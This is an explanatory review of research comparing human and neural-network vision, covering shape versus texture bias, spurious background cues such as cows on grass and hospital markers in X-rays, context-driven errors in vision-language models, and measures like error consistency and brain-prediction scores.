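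Comparing people and networks on the same altered images is safer. With the filter, people lost 2% of their accuracy and the standard ResNet-50 lost 20%, so this network does depend on texture more than people do, despite the paper's title. But it also lost more accuracy than people did when the images lost colour or either kind of shape, so at least some of the difference is a general fragility to altered images.

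There is a further difficulty in interpreting the human scores. People lost only 3% of their accuracy when the coarser shuffle disrupted global shape, which might seem to show that they hardly use it. But an observer with several ways to recognise an object can lose one of them and barely suffer. Suppose that two observers can each recognise 90% of objects by shape alone. One can also recognise 90% by texture alone, and the other only 20%. If the two routes succeed or fail independently, and an observer gets the object right whenever either works, their accuracies would be:

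- with both cues: 1 − (0.1 × 0.1) = 99% for the first observer, and 1 − (0.1 × 0.8) = 92% for the second
- without shape: 90% for the first, and 20% for the second

The first observer's relative accuracy without shape is 91% and the second's is 22%, although both are equally good at using shape. Suppressing a cue measures how much an observer needs it when the other cues remain. Testing whether an observer can use global shape at all requires removing the other cues.

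### Medical and satellite images

Suppression also works on images where a cue-conflict test would make little sense, such as X-rays and aerial photographs. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on five collections of medical images and five of aerial and satellite images, and compared them with networks trained on everyday photographs. They rescaled the scores so that 0 meant chance-level accuracy and 1 meant accuracy on the unaltered images.

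The networks for everyday photographs depended most on local shape and performed almost as well without texture or colour. Removing colour generally did more damage to the medical networks. Their images included tissue slides, blood cells and skin lesions, for which colour often helps with diagnosis. Chest X-rays were an exception because they have no colour. Reducing texture did moderate damage on tissue slides and blood cells and little on retinas and skin lesions. It caused large losses in all five collections of aerial and satellite images, where removing colour also hurt performance. Many categories in these images, such as fields and residential areas, have no characteristic outline.

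These differences make human-like shape preference hard to treat as a general standard. A network that identifies farmland by its texture is probably using the right cue. Burgert and colleagues cite a warning from research on skin lesions that pushing a network to rely on shape may be counterproductive. Relying on colour is a fault if the colour comes from something like the camera rather than from the disease, but testing with greyscale images can't show which is the case.

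### Silhouettes with the parts in the wrong place

*Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity* (Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck, 2016) found that networks trained on photographs become sensitive to small variations in shape and can account for many human judgments about shape. But a network can be sensitive to contours without combining them into a whole object.

In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) first filled silhouettes with the surfaces of other objects, such as a teapot with the dimples of a golf ball. Shape had some influence on the networks' answers for man-made objects but little or none for animals. The networks failed completely on glass figurines and outline drawings but recognised some plain silhouettes.

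The researchers then altered the silhouettes in two ways. In one set, they kept the local contours but disrupted the global shape. Human accuracy fell to 28%, while the networks gave the same labels as before. In the other set, they kept the global shape but changed the fine detail of the contour. People recognised these without difficulty, but the networks could no longer classify them correctly. People did much worse on the silhouettes with disrupted global shape than on the shuffled photographs because plain silhouettes have no texture or colour that people could use instead.

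York University's *Research: Even smartest AI models don't match human visual processing* describes a similar experiment that Nicholas Baker and James Elder reported in 2022. They made images they called "Frankensteins" by taking animal silhouettes apart and putting them back together the wrong way round, which kept the local features intact but made the overall shape wrong. The rearrangement made recognition harder for people but not for the networks. Changes to the training and architecture meant to make the networks more like the brain did not remove this difference, and no network accurately predicted people's answers to individual images.

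A network that still recognizes objects when their parts are misplaced can also mistake a jumble of parts for an object, or fail to identify which parts belong together when several objects overlap. Its tolerance of misplaced parts therefore may not make it more robust than a person.

### Anagrams and broken contours

More recent tests include transformers and models trained on much larger datasets, and their results are more favourable to the models. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) used pairs of images made from the same pieces, arranged to depict a different kind of object in each image. A model gets credit only if it recognises both objects. Because the pieces are the same, a model that ignores their arrangement cannot tell the images apart. As a check, the researchers tested BagNet, a network that can process only small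 patches, and it scored no better than chance.

Scores varied widely across the 86 models. The best were transformers trained without labels or with captions, including DINOv2, SigLIP2 and EVA-CLIP. The high-scoring models lost the ability when the researchers prevented distant patches from exchanging information inside them, which is good evidence that these models were combining information from across the image. Higher-scoring models also did better on other shape-related tests, such as recognising objects in noise.

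This score has an advantage over shape bias because it doesn't set shape against texture, and a model can be good at using both. Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2026) use the term "configural processing" in *When Models See Wholes* for the ability to combine local parts into a coherent global shape. The anagram results show that some current models have at least part of this ability.

Another way to test for it is to break the outline into pieces and see how many an observer needs. Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Contour integration in humans and CNNs*, gave 50 people and 1,038 networks pictures from 12 everyday categories, such as bananas and shovels, starting with highly fragmented black-and-white versions. People were accurate even when little of the contour remained. Most networks did barely better than guessing, and only those trained on billions of images came close to people.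 People also recognised objects made of short lines that followed the contour more easily than objects made of dots. Networks that also did better with lines than dots were more accurate overall, so joining up lines seems to help a model do the task.

### The 2026 comparison of over 200 networks

In September 2026 Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University published a broader comparison in the journal *iScience*. According to Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026), they altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories and showed them to people and to more than 200 deep neural networks. They turned some pictures into solid black silhouettes and reduced others to a pattern, such as fur, with no recognisable outline. In a third set, they filled the frame with many small copies of objects, which kept the internal detail but removed the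 usual outline.

No network reproduced the human pattern of results across all conditions. The networks consistently did worse than people when only the silhouette was available. Spektrum's *Maschinelles Sehen* mentions some strange mistakes, such as altered pictures that AI took for crossword puzzles.

The finding that no network matched people in every condition is weaker than it may sound, because a model could recognise silhouettes nearly as well as people do and still miss the human pattern by being better or worse at recognising fur. The type of model also matters a great deal, as the results with anagrams and broken contours show. Südostschweiz describes the networks only as very varied in design and training, so it is unclear from its account how far the result applies to the vision–language models that people now use.

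Those models can recognise at least some simple shapes. The University of Auckland's *Blindspots in AI vision revealed in study* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave AI systems the kind of tests a neurologist might use with a stroke patient. The systems recognised the outline of a banana and the silhouette of a bear but had trouble with other parts of the tests. This is compatible with a lower average score on silhouettes, since a banana is an easy case.

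### Is convolution to blame?

Kayyam (2026) disagrees with Burgert and colleagues in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML. Kayyam argues that the architecture of purely feed-forward convolutional networks, which process an image in a single pass without feedback, causes their texture bias. Each filter covers only a small region of the image, and later steps discard information about exactly where each feature was. On this view, more data and augmentation will not solve the problem.

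Kayyam criticizes the original cue-conflict images for having texture in the background, and suppression experiments for never removing a cue completely. Kayyam instead proposes putting texture only on the object and keeping the background neutral, as Baker and colleagues did.

Kayyam trained small networks on 5,000 images of 28 by 28 pixels, without augmentation. Squares always had stripes and circles always had dots, so either shape or texture was enough to classify every training image correctly. The objects varied in size and position, and Kayyam repeated each test ten times. When Kayyam reversed the pairing in the test images, the networks followed the texture. They also did better with texture alone than with shape alone, so the conflict and suppression tests agreed.

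This experiment clearly shows that networks can rely on texture more than shape even when both cues are equally reliable. But the texture may be easier to learn, because the stripes cover the whole surface of a square while its corners occupy only four small places. The result may therefore depend on the choice of shapes and patterns.

The experiment also gives little reason to attribute the preference for texture to convolution in particular. Kayyam tested a vision transformer and a multilayer perceptron, a simple network with no convolution and no built-in preference for nearby pixels. Both also did better with texture alone than with shape alone, so something other than convolution must contribute to the preference. Kayyam did find that a convolutional network with sparse activity, in which only a few units respond at a time, relied more on shape, so architecture can matter. But the improvement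 did not carry over to textured images of handwritten digits or clothing.

Burgert and colleagues tested two versions of ResNet-50, and their results are a more serious problem for Kayyam's position, because changing only the training more than doubled the accuracy that remained under the finer shuffle. Kayyam replies that such training changes a network's behaviour but not the underlying mechanism, and that the bias returns when the images change. Cutler and colleagues provide some evidence for this, having found that training on painted photographs barely affected shape bias on their own images. Still, Burgert and colleagues found that several other convolutional networks depended heavily on local shape even with modern training, and they leave open how much of this is due to architecture and how much to training.

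### Three meanings of "shape"

Much of the disagreement is about what "shape" and "texture" mean. If a piece of a shuffled tiger photograph contains an eye and some stripes, Burgert and colleagues would count the eye as local shape and the stripes as texture. In the original cue-conflict test, both could be part of the "texture" image. Kayyam's paper, *Position: Evidence and Implications of Texture Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), argues that what looks like shape bias is usually reliance on local fragments, and that genuine shape understanding concerns only the relations between parts. A network that recognises tigers by their eyes therefore relies on shape by Burgert and colleagues' definition but not by Kayyam's.

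The claim that convolutional networks rely mainly on texture looks doubtful for ordinary photographs if "texture" means only repeating surface patterns, but much more plausible, at least for older networks, if it means any local information that survives rearrangement. The standard ResNet-50's large drop in performance under the finer shuffle is compatible with the broader definition, because cutting a photograph into 36 pieces destroys many local parts as well as their arrangement.

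Some findings don't depend on the definition. Older convolutional networks with standard training rely more on small details than people do, and much less on how the parts fit together. People can use global shape alone, and most networks are worse at this. The difference is smaller in some large transformers, and training can reduce it even in a convolutional network.

The suppression experiment with photographs also left an important cue, the background, in place. A shuffled picture of a cow in a field has as much grass as the original, and its greyscale version still shows a field, so the background may explain some of the accuracy that networks kept.

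## Backgrounds and other misleading correlations in photographs

A background can be a very good cue. Suppose a training set has 1,000 cows, 950 of them on grass, and 1,000 camels, 950 of them on sand. A rule that calls anything on grass a cow and anything on sand a camel is right 95% of the time on this set. That is better than a rule based only on the animal that is right 90% of the time, whatever the background.

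| Group | Pictures | Background rule | Animal rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cows on grass | 950 | 100% | 90% |
| Cows on sand | 50 | 0% | 90% |
| Camels on sand | 950 | 100% | 90% |
| Camels on grass | 50 | 0% | 90% |
| All pictures | 2,000 | 95% | 90% |

The background rule has higher overall accuracy than the animal rule, although it gets every exception wrong. Worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the group where a rule does worst, is 0% for the background rule and 90% for the animal rule. To calculate it, someone has to decide in advance which groups matter and sort the pictures into them. A model can therefore have good worst-group accuracy and still depend on a cue that nobody thought of.

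### Why training can favour the background

A network can combine the two rules, but in this example that doesn't help it classify the exceptions. The animal rule is wrong on 190 of the 1,900 ordinary pictures and right on 90 of the 100 exceptions, so the two rules disagree on 280 pictures, and the background rule is right on 190 of those. Even a very capable network would therefore do best on this training set by following the background whenever the two rules disagree.

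That changes if the animal rule is 98% accurate. The two rules then give different answers on 136 pictures, and the animal rule is right on 98 of them. An ideal learner would now use the animal rule, but a real network may not, because what it learns also depends on how easily it can extract each cue.

A very simple model shows why. Suppose that its score for "cow" is the sum of two terms, one for the background and one for the animal, and that each term is a signal multiplied by an adjustable weight. Both weights start at zero. With the usual loss function for classification, the first training step gives each cue an influence on the score in proportion to:

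(signal size)² × (share of pictures where the cue is right − share where it is wrong)

If the background signal is twice as large as the animal signal, the background's influence after one training step is 4 × (0.95 − 0.05) = 3.6, and the animal's is 1 × (0.98 − 0.02) = 0.96. The background has nearly four times as much influence, even though it is the less reliable cue.

Learning about the animal then slows down, because each picture affects the weights in proportion to the probability that the model still gives to the wrong answer. That probability starts at 0.5 for each of the 2,000 pictures, for a total of 1,000. Once the background alone makes the model 95% confident, the total falls by about four fifths, to 1,900 × 0.05 + 100 × 0.95 = 190.

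With enough training, this simple model would catch up, since its final answers don't depend on the sizes of the signals. Networks with more layers may not catch up. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) made artificial datasets with two cues and varied how well each predicted the label ("predictivity") and how easily a model could extract it ("availability"). Linear models showed little bias towards the more available cue, but networks with a single hidden layer over-relied on it, even when the other cue was more predictive.

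### Animals, birds and hospitals

*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) tested how well a network classifies photographs from new places, using images from camera traps, the motion-triggered cameras that biologists leave outdoors. A camera trap doesn't move, so all its photographs share a background. The researchers trained a network on photographs from some of 20 locations in the American Southwest. It misclassified 19% of new photographs from the same locations and 41% of those from other locations.

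Cropping the photographs to the animal lowered the error rates to 8% in familiar places and 20% in new ones. Cropping removes much of the background, so this suggests that the background caused some of the errors. But the error rate was still more than twice as high in new places. Cameras also differ in their angle, lighting and distance from the animals, and the network may have depended on those too.

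In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) gained more control over the background by separating it from the objects in ImageNet photographs. The photographs came from nine broad classes, such as dogs, insects and musical instruments. Networks trained on the backgrounds alone were right 40% to 50% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. When the researchers pasted each object onto the most misleading background they could find, a network misclassified up to about 88% of objects. Ordinary background swaps caused far fewer errors. More accurate networks also tended to depend less on backgrounds, which supports the view that better models will partly overcome the problem.

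The bird experiment of Kirichenko and colleagues used Waterbirds, a dataset with the correlation deliberately built in. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues introduced it in 2019, making its 11,788 pictures by pasting cut-out birds onto photographs of land or water. In the training set, 95% of birds had the matching background, and only 56 pictures showed a water bird on land. A standard ResNet-50 was 97.3% accurate on test pictures with the same proportions, but only 60% accurate on the combination of bird type and background it handled worst. It had labelled every training picture correctly, including those 56, so it seems to have memorised the exceptions without learning much from them.

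The same method works for correlations that don't involve the background. *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (2026) uses Waterbirds and CelebA, a collection of 202,599 photographs of celebrities in which most people with blond hair are women. A network trained on CelebA to recognise hair colour may use gender as a cue and do badly on blond men.

In medicine, the misleading cue can be the hospital where the image was taken. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from several American hospital systems. About a third of the X-rays from Mount Sinai in New York showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those from the National Institutes of Health. A network could identify which of the two an X-ray came from with more than 99.9% accuracy. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the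 picture to mark left and right.

They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random patient with the disease than to one without it (0.5 is guessing). A network trained on X-rays from both sites had an AUC of 0.93 on new X-rays from those sites and 0.82 on ones from Indiana University. Ranking patients only by hospital gave an AUC of 0.86 at the original two sites. The network did much better than guessing in Indiana, so it had learned something about pneumonia, but much less than its score at the original sites suggested.

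This problem is harder to notice than a network's failure to recognize a cow on a beach. A hospital that tested the network only on its own mixture of X-rays would have seen excellent results, and a doctor has no reason to look at the metal token.

### Missed objects and false reports

Vision–language models learn from much more varied pictures than these networks did, and developers rarely train them to name one narrow set of objects. In *SpurLens*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) tested whether such models still depend on an object's usual surroundings. They asked GPT-4 to list things that often appear with an object, such as a road with a fire hydrant. An object detector then ranked photographs by how clearly they contained each one. The researchers took the top and bottom 50 or 100 photographs in each ranking and asked the model, in three wordings, whether it saw the object.

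They did this with photographs that contained the object and with others that didn't. For each object, they reported the results for the cue that made the most difference. The table shows the averages on COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes.

| Model | Object recognised, cue present | Object recognised, cue absent | False report, cue present | False report, cue absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
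| Qwen2-VL | 95.3% | 80.1% | 13.5% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3.5 | 96.9% | 86.4% | 6.8% | 0.3% |
| Llama-3.2 | 95.0% | 80.0% | 18.1% | 3.8% |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 95.6% | 79.6% | 21.8% | 2.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0% | 67.6% | 11.2% | 1.4% |

Choosing the strongest cue for each object probably exaggerates the differences in recognition. Suppose that a model recognises an object in 90% of photographs, whatever surrounds it. With 100 photographs at each end, the difference for one cue would vary by about 4 points through chance, and the largest of 20 independent differences would average about 8. Hosseini and colleagues found that the effect was statistically significant compared with a random baseline, so it is real, but it may well be smaller than it appears in the table. The differences in false reports are more convincing, because false reports are so rare without the cue that chance would seldom produce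 differences this large.

Qwen3.5, released in February 2026, is the newest model in the table. Its results on COCO are better than those of Qwen2-VL, but they are worse on photographs from 100 ImageNet classes. There it recognised 97.0% of objects with the cue and 83.3% without it, and made false reports 18.8% of the time with the cue and 1.9% without it. The version tested has only 9 billion parameters, so its results are weak evidence about the largest models of 2026. The researchers warn against using their results to rank models, since the method doesn't always find each model's strongest cue.

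In a further experiment, they deleted the image patches containing the object before the model processed them. Qwen2-VL still reported the object in 35% of COCO photographs with a strong cue and 15% of those without. The missing patches leave a hole roughly the shape of the object, which may itself be a clue, but the hole doesn't explain why the surroundings made a difference.

Instructions in the prompt helped little. Telling LLaVA to focus on key details and avoid misleading backgrounds raised its false reports from 12.5% to 24.6% when the cue was present. Asking Qwen2-VL to describe the picture first cut its false reports from 9.5% to 4.0%, but mostly by making it less likely to say yes in general. The share of objects it recognised without the cue also fell, from 92% to 82%.

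Li, Ling and colleagues (2025), in *ORIC*, found a much larger effect in a larger model. They took 50 yes-or-no questions about objects in photographs and, for the same photographs, asked about different objects, chosen so that the scene suggested the wrong answer. For a baseball field, they replaced "Is there a baseball bat?" with "Is there a vehicle?", and the correct answer was still yes. For a field with a cow, they replaced a question about a truck with one about a sheep, and the correct answer was still no. GPT-5 had a perfect score on the original questions but an F1 score of 61 on the new ones. F1 accounts for both missed objects and false reports, and guessing scores about 50. Three smaller models dropped from at least 96 to about 58.

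Low-level visual difficulty could explain some of the drop. Li and colleagues rule it out because the photographs were identical, but the objects were different. A vehicle at the edge of a baseball field may be much harder to see than a bat, and a cow looks more like a sheep than like a truck. The full benchmark of 2,000 questions has a similar problem. The questions whose answer is yes concern objects that cover less of the photograph than most others in it. GPT-5 scored 79 on these questions. Two object detectors, which search for a named object and draw a box around it, scored 72, so many of the questions may be difficult for reasons other than context.

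### Tracing an error to its cue

Photographs of a fire hydrant in a warehouse differ from photographs of one in a street in more ways than the missing road. To isolate a cue, one needs pairs of pictures that differ in little else. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, made such pairs with an image generator, starting from mistakes that a model had already made:

1. GPT-4o answered 55,911 multiple-choice questions about pictures and got 11,225 wrong.
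2. The researchers asked GPT-4o which of these errors a spurious cue could explain. It picked out 1,717, and human reviewers agreed on 194.
3. For each of the 194, they generated ten pictures with the suspected cue and ten without it. The correct answer was the same for both. In one case, a person in bright sunshine either did or didn't hold an umbrella, and the question was about the weather.
4. They kept the 124 cases in which the cue lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 percentage points or more.

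The last step makes the evidence causal, but with ten pictures on each side, a difference of 30 points is only three pictures, so some cases may have passed by luck. The 124 cases include ski poles that led a model to say that a walker was skiing, and a nearby lake that led it to say that someone was wet. These cases make up about 1% of GPT-4o's errors. The true share is probably higher, because the filtering was strict and relied on GPT-4o to suggest the cause, but these figures are not evidence that spurious cues explain most mistakes.

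Yang and colleagues tested 15 models on the original 124 questions. None scored above 35.0%, while guessing would give 40.7%. These scores make the models look worse than they are, because the researchers chose questions that had fooled GPT-4o, and models trained on similar data tend to make similar mistakes. On the generated pictures with the misleading cue, OpenAI's o3 scored 50%, compared with 85% on ordinary questions from the same sources. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

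Warnings worked better here than in the experiments with SpurLens. Prompting GPT-4o to list possible spurious cues and then answer without relying on them raised its accuracy on the original questions from 16% to 42% and lowered its accuracy on ordinary questions by only two percentage points. It was still barely better than guessing on questions with a misleading cue.

Fine-tuning had a much larger effect. The researchers trained two models on generated pictures for some of the 124 cases and tested them on the others.

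| Model and training | Unseen misleading cues | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, no fine-tuning | 35.2% | 81.2% |
| Fine-tuned on misleading pictures | 78.4% | 67.2% |
| Fine-tuned on a mixture | 64.8% | 74.5% |
| Llama-3.2-11B, no fine-tuning | 41.6% | 73.4% |
| Fine-tuned on misleading pictures | 80.0% | 56.8% |
| Fine-tuned on a mixture | 71.2% | 64.7% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that models can learn a general skill of ignoring a dominant but unreliable cue. But the cue suggested the wrong answer in every misleading picture, so the models may simply have learned to distrust the obvious answer. That would improve performance on new misleading cues and hurt it on ordinary questions, where the obvious answer is usually right, and the table shows this pattern. Testing the fine-tuned models on the matching pictures without the misleading cue would help distinguish the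 two explanations. The test set was also small, with about 25 unseen cases.

Under either explanation, the losses on ordinary questions suggest that some of these models' everyday accuracy comes from the same correlations that mislead them, as one would expect from the cow and camel example.

### People use the scene too

Backgrounds affect how well people recognize objects. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Stephen Palmer showed people a scene such as a kitchen and then flashed an object. People identified a loaf of bread more accurately after seeing the kitchen than after seeing no scene. They did worst with objects that didn't belong in the scene but looked like something that did, such as a mailbox shaped like a loaf. In 2004 Jodi Davenport and Mary Potter showed people an object and its background together for 80 milliseconds. People were better at naming a football player on a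 pitch or a priest in a church than when the player was in the church and the priest was on the pitch.

This is mostly a sensible way to see. *Learning to See the Elephant in the Room* (2022) gives the example of a tiny object on a table, which could be a fork but never an elephant. Context becomes a problem when it overrides good evidence about the object itself, and a calculation can separate the two cases. In the training set of cows and camels, grass makes a cow 19 times as likely as a camel. If the background and the animal give independent evidence, an ideal observer multiplies the odds from each:

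- A camel stands on grass in plain view, and its appearance favours "camel" by 1,000 to 1. The combined odds are 1,000 / 19, or about 53 to 1 for a camel.
- The same camel is far away and blurred, and its appearance favours "camel" by only 3 to 1. The combined odds are 19 / 3, or about 6 to 1 for a cow.

A mistake about the camel in plain view is evidence of a fault, but a mistake about the blurred camel isn't, because the ideal observer makes it too. Li and colleagues similarly explain their own results as strong expectations from the scene outweighing weak evidence from the object. Many of their objects are small, so people may also make some of these errors at a glance. Their human checkers found only 2% of a sample of the questions faulty, but checking a question with unlimited time is a different task from answering it.

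The odds of 19 to 1 are also correct only where cows and camels appear against each background as often as they do in the training set. In a country where camels graze on grass, even an ideal observer would need to learn new odds.

*VLMs using language-guided inference capture context-sensitivity of human object recognition behavior* (Rajaei, Cichy and Soltanian-Zadeh, 2026) compared how well people and vision models recognised computer-generated objects in indoor scenes and in versions of those scenes scrambled until nothing in them was recognisable. People recognised the objects better in the intact scenes, especially when an object was partly hidden or faced an unusual way. Conventionally trained convolutional networks and vision transformers did not show this benefit. Models trained with language, such as CLIP, came closer to people's behaviour, and were closest when they chose among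 written descriptions of the objects.

A network can learn that green patches go with cows without representing a field as a place where some things are likely and others aren't. This may be why networks that rely heavily on grass and water gain nothing from a coherent room. The rendered rooms also looked unlike the network's training photographs, so the patterns it had learned may not have applied. Older networks can thus depend on backgrounds more than people do when the background is misleading, and benefit from them less when the object is hard to see.

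## Comparing mistakes, similarity judgements and illusions

Suppose a person and a network each recognise 80 out of 100 blurred photographs, but the person misses only animals and the network misses only vehicles. They are equally accurate, yet they probably rely on different information. Researchers can detect this difference by comparing the answers image by image, without deciding in advance which cue to remove or set against another. However, the comparison doesn't identify the cue responsible.

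### How to measure shared mistakes

*Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) proposed a score for comparing two observers' mistakes, called error consistency. Both observers classify the same images, and the score depends only on whether each answer is right or wrong. The observers agree on an image if both are right or both are wrong, and the observed agreement, c_obs, is the share of images on which they agree.

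Some agreement happens by chance. If the observers have accuracies p₁ and p₂ and their mistakes are unrelated, the expected agreement is the chance that both are right plus the chance that both are wrong:

c_exp = p₁ × p₂ + (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂)

Agreement can exceed this by at most 1 − c_exp. Error consistency, κ (kappa), is the share of that distance that the observers actually cover:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

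A κ of 1 means that the observers fail on exactly the same images, and 0 means that they share no more mistakes than chance would produce. For two observers who are each right on 80% of images and agree on 84%:

- c_exp = (0.8 × 0.8) + (0.2 × 0.2) = 0.68
- κ = (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5

With 100 images, these observers would share 12 of their 20 mistakes, compared with 4 by chance.

Correcting for chance matters most when accuracy is high. Two observers who are each 95% accurate agree on at least 90% of images, even if they never get the same image wrong. In that case κ is about −0.05.

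The correction doesn't remove every effect of accuracy, however. A model that is much more accurate than people can't get a high score, however human its remaining mistakes are. Suppose a person is right on 80% of images, a model is right on 95%, and the person misses every image the model misses. They agree on 85% of images, and chance agreement is 77%, so κ is 0.08/0.23, or about 0.35.

A high κ doesn't prove that two observers work the same way either. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of two sorting algorithms that always produce the same list by different steps. Two observers may also share mistakes because some images are hard for anyone, such as those where the object is tiny.

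The researchers applied the score to 16 networks trained on ImageNet, using the human answers from the original cue-conflict experiment, which also included tests with line drawings and silhouettes. People agreed with one another well beyond chance about which images were hard, and the networks agreed with one another even more. But κ between networks and people was close to zero for the cue-conflict images and the line drawings. CORnet-S, a network modelled on the primate visual system, behaved much like an ordinary ResNet-50.

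### Larger comparisons and the human ceiling

*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) extended the comparison to 52 models and 17 sets of altered images. Ninety people gave a total of 85,120 answers, seeing each image for a fifth of a second. The best models were more accurate than people on most of the sets, although people might have done better with a longer look.

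More accurate models made more human-like mistakes on the five image sets where people were still more accurate than the models: sketches, silhouettes, line drawings, cue-conflict images and blurred images. On these sets, CLIP's mistakes were the most human-like among the models trained on large datasets. On the other 12 sets, where the models had overtaken people, further gains in accuracy did not make their mistakes more human-like. The limit on κ may partly explain this, because a model that is already more accurate than people can only improve by correctly classifying more of the images that people find hard.

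The study also compared networks with one another. The table shows their error consistency with a standard ResNet-50.

| Network | Sketches | Painted photographs | Line drawings | Silhouettes | Cue-conflict images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, same training images | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Small vision transformer, same training images | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| ResNet-50, trained on painted photographs | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.27 |

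Networks with different architectures but the same training images made more similar mistakes than networks with the same architecture but different training images. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that networks trained on the same data learn the same shortcuts. The very low κ for painted photographs is weaker evidence than it looks, because a network trained on such pictures is probably much more accurate on them, and that alone lowers κ. If networks trained on the same data do learn the same shortcuts, using a second model to check the first is less useful than it seems, because both may make the same mistake.

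Averages over many kinds of distortion have a further problem. The settings of a blur filter and a noise generator have no common scale, and at the highest settings people can only guess. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* therefore ranks each distortion by how much it lowers human accuracy. The researchers convert each accuracy a to a logit, ln(a / (1 − a)), which spreads out values close to 100%. The score for a distortion is then:

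Δ = (mean logit with distortion − mean logit without) / standard deviation without

Without distortion, the mean logit was 2.14 (about 89% accuracy) and the standard deviation was 0.28. A distortion that reduced everyone's accuracy to 70% (a logit of 0.85) would score about −4.6. The researchers sorted the distortions into four groups by this score and left out the hardest group, in which people did no better than guessing.

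Researchers compared 31 models with people on error consistency and on a stricter measure of whether two observers choose the same wrong label for images they both get wrong. The two measures can diverge. When contrast was very low, people were highly consistent in which images they got wrong but seldom gave the same wrong answer.

The vision–language models were the most consistently human-like under both moderate and severe distortion. Convolutional networks were more human-like than vision transformers under moderate distortion, and the order reversed when the distortion was severe. No model came close to the human ceiling, the level of agreement between one person and another.

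A model could in principle exceed the human ceiling by predicting a person's answers better than another person does. Two people disagree partly because each has lapses of attention, and a model that always gave the most common human answer would have no such lapses. Falling well short of the ceiling is therefore good evidence of a real difference. But only four people saw each level of distortion, so the ceiling is uncertain. The vision–language models were versions of CLIP and BLIP, so the results may not apply to the much larger models people now talk to.

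### Judging which pictures are alike

Comparing mistakes reveals nothing about the images that both observers get right, but similarity judgements can help with these. In an odd-one-out task, a person sees three images and picks the one that differs most from the other two. Given a zebra, a horse and a striped shirt, someone who groups them by pattern will pick the horse, and someone who groups the animals together will pick the shirt. Researchers can find a model's choice by comparing the numbers it computes internally for each image. The two images with the most similar numbers form a pair, and the third is the odd one out. People's judgements can also serve as training data for making models more human-like.

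de Paolis, Baroni and colleagues (2026), in *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models*, used a version of the task that has a right answer. They started with photographs of textures and made three artificial versions of each, ranging from simple black-and-white patterns to realistic imitations. On each trial, 51 people saw three textures for a fifth of a second. Two were of the same type, such as photographs, and the third was of another. The more often people failed to find the odd one, the more alike the two types must have looked.

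For the models, the researchers took each texture's nearest neighbour among images of one type and checked whether the corresponding images of another type were also close neighbours. All three vision transformers they tested, including CLIP, closely matched the human results, but the one convolutional network, VGG-19, did not.

This is weak evidence for a general difference between architectures. Four types of texture make six pairs, so each correlation is based on only six points. Three of those pairs include the simple black-and-white patterns, which people easily told apart from everything else, so a model could match people fairly well just by treating those patterns as unusual. The researchers also acknowledge that they tested only one convolutional network, although they expect others to give similar results.

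In *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks*, de Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues (2026) tested whether the networks that best model object recognition also represent textures in the most human way. They used each of 12 networks to sort 5,640 photographs of textures into 47 groups, based only on which visual features occurred together. They then compared these groups with 47 categories based on human descriptions, such as "striped" and "bumpy". Even the best network's groups captured only about half of the information in the human categories.

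How well a network did had little correlation (−0.13) with its average score on Brain-Score, a set of tests that compare networks with primate brains and human behaviour in object recognition. But with only 12 networks, a correlation would need to reach about 0.58 to be statistically significant, so a moderate relationship is still possible. Eight of the networks also came from just two families, ResNet and DenseNet.

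These results make it hard to rank models by how human-like they are. Convolutional networks made the more human-like mistakes under moderate distortion, but the only convolutional network in the odd-one-out study was the worst match for human judgements of texture.

### Are more accurate models becoming less human-like?

Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Can deep neural networks learn biological vision?*, argue that making networks more accurate now makes them worse models of primate vision. Part of their evidence comes from the inferior temporal (IT) cortex, a brain area that monkeys use to recognise objects. Researchers show the same images to a monkey and a network, fit a formula that predicts the responses of the monkey's neurons from the network's activity, and test the formula on new images. The predictions improved as networks approached 70% accuracy on ImageNet, at which point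 they explained about half of the variation in the neurons' responses. Networks with higher accuracy than that made worse predictions. EVA-02, a 2023 model that outperforms people on a version of ImageNet, predicted the responses about as well as a network from 2019.

In an online game called ClickMe, people marked the regions of a photograph they considered most useful for recognising the object in it. Linsley and colleagues also compared these regions with the pixels that most affected each network's decision. As networks became more accurate, the match again improved at first and then declined sharply.

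Hernández-Cámara, Jaén-Lorites and colleagues (2025) found a similar trade-off in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?*, using 3,000 distorted pictures that people had rated for visible damage. A model scores high if its internal representations change most for the pictures that look most damaged to people. Larger models scored lower, as did models trained on each image more times. Stronger augmentation also lowered the score, although it raised shape bias in Hermann and colleagues' experiments.

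Linsley and colleagues accept that networks' mistakes have become more like people's, so much of the dispute is about what the measures mean.

| Measure | What people or monkeys provide | Trend as models become more accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Error consistency | Right and wrong answers on altered images | More human-like where people are still ahead, little change elsewhere |
| Importance maps | Regions that people consider useful | More human-like at first, then less |
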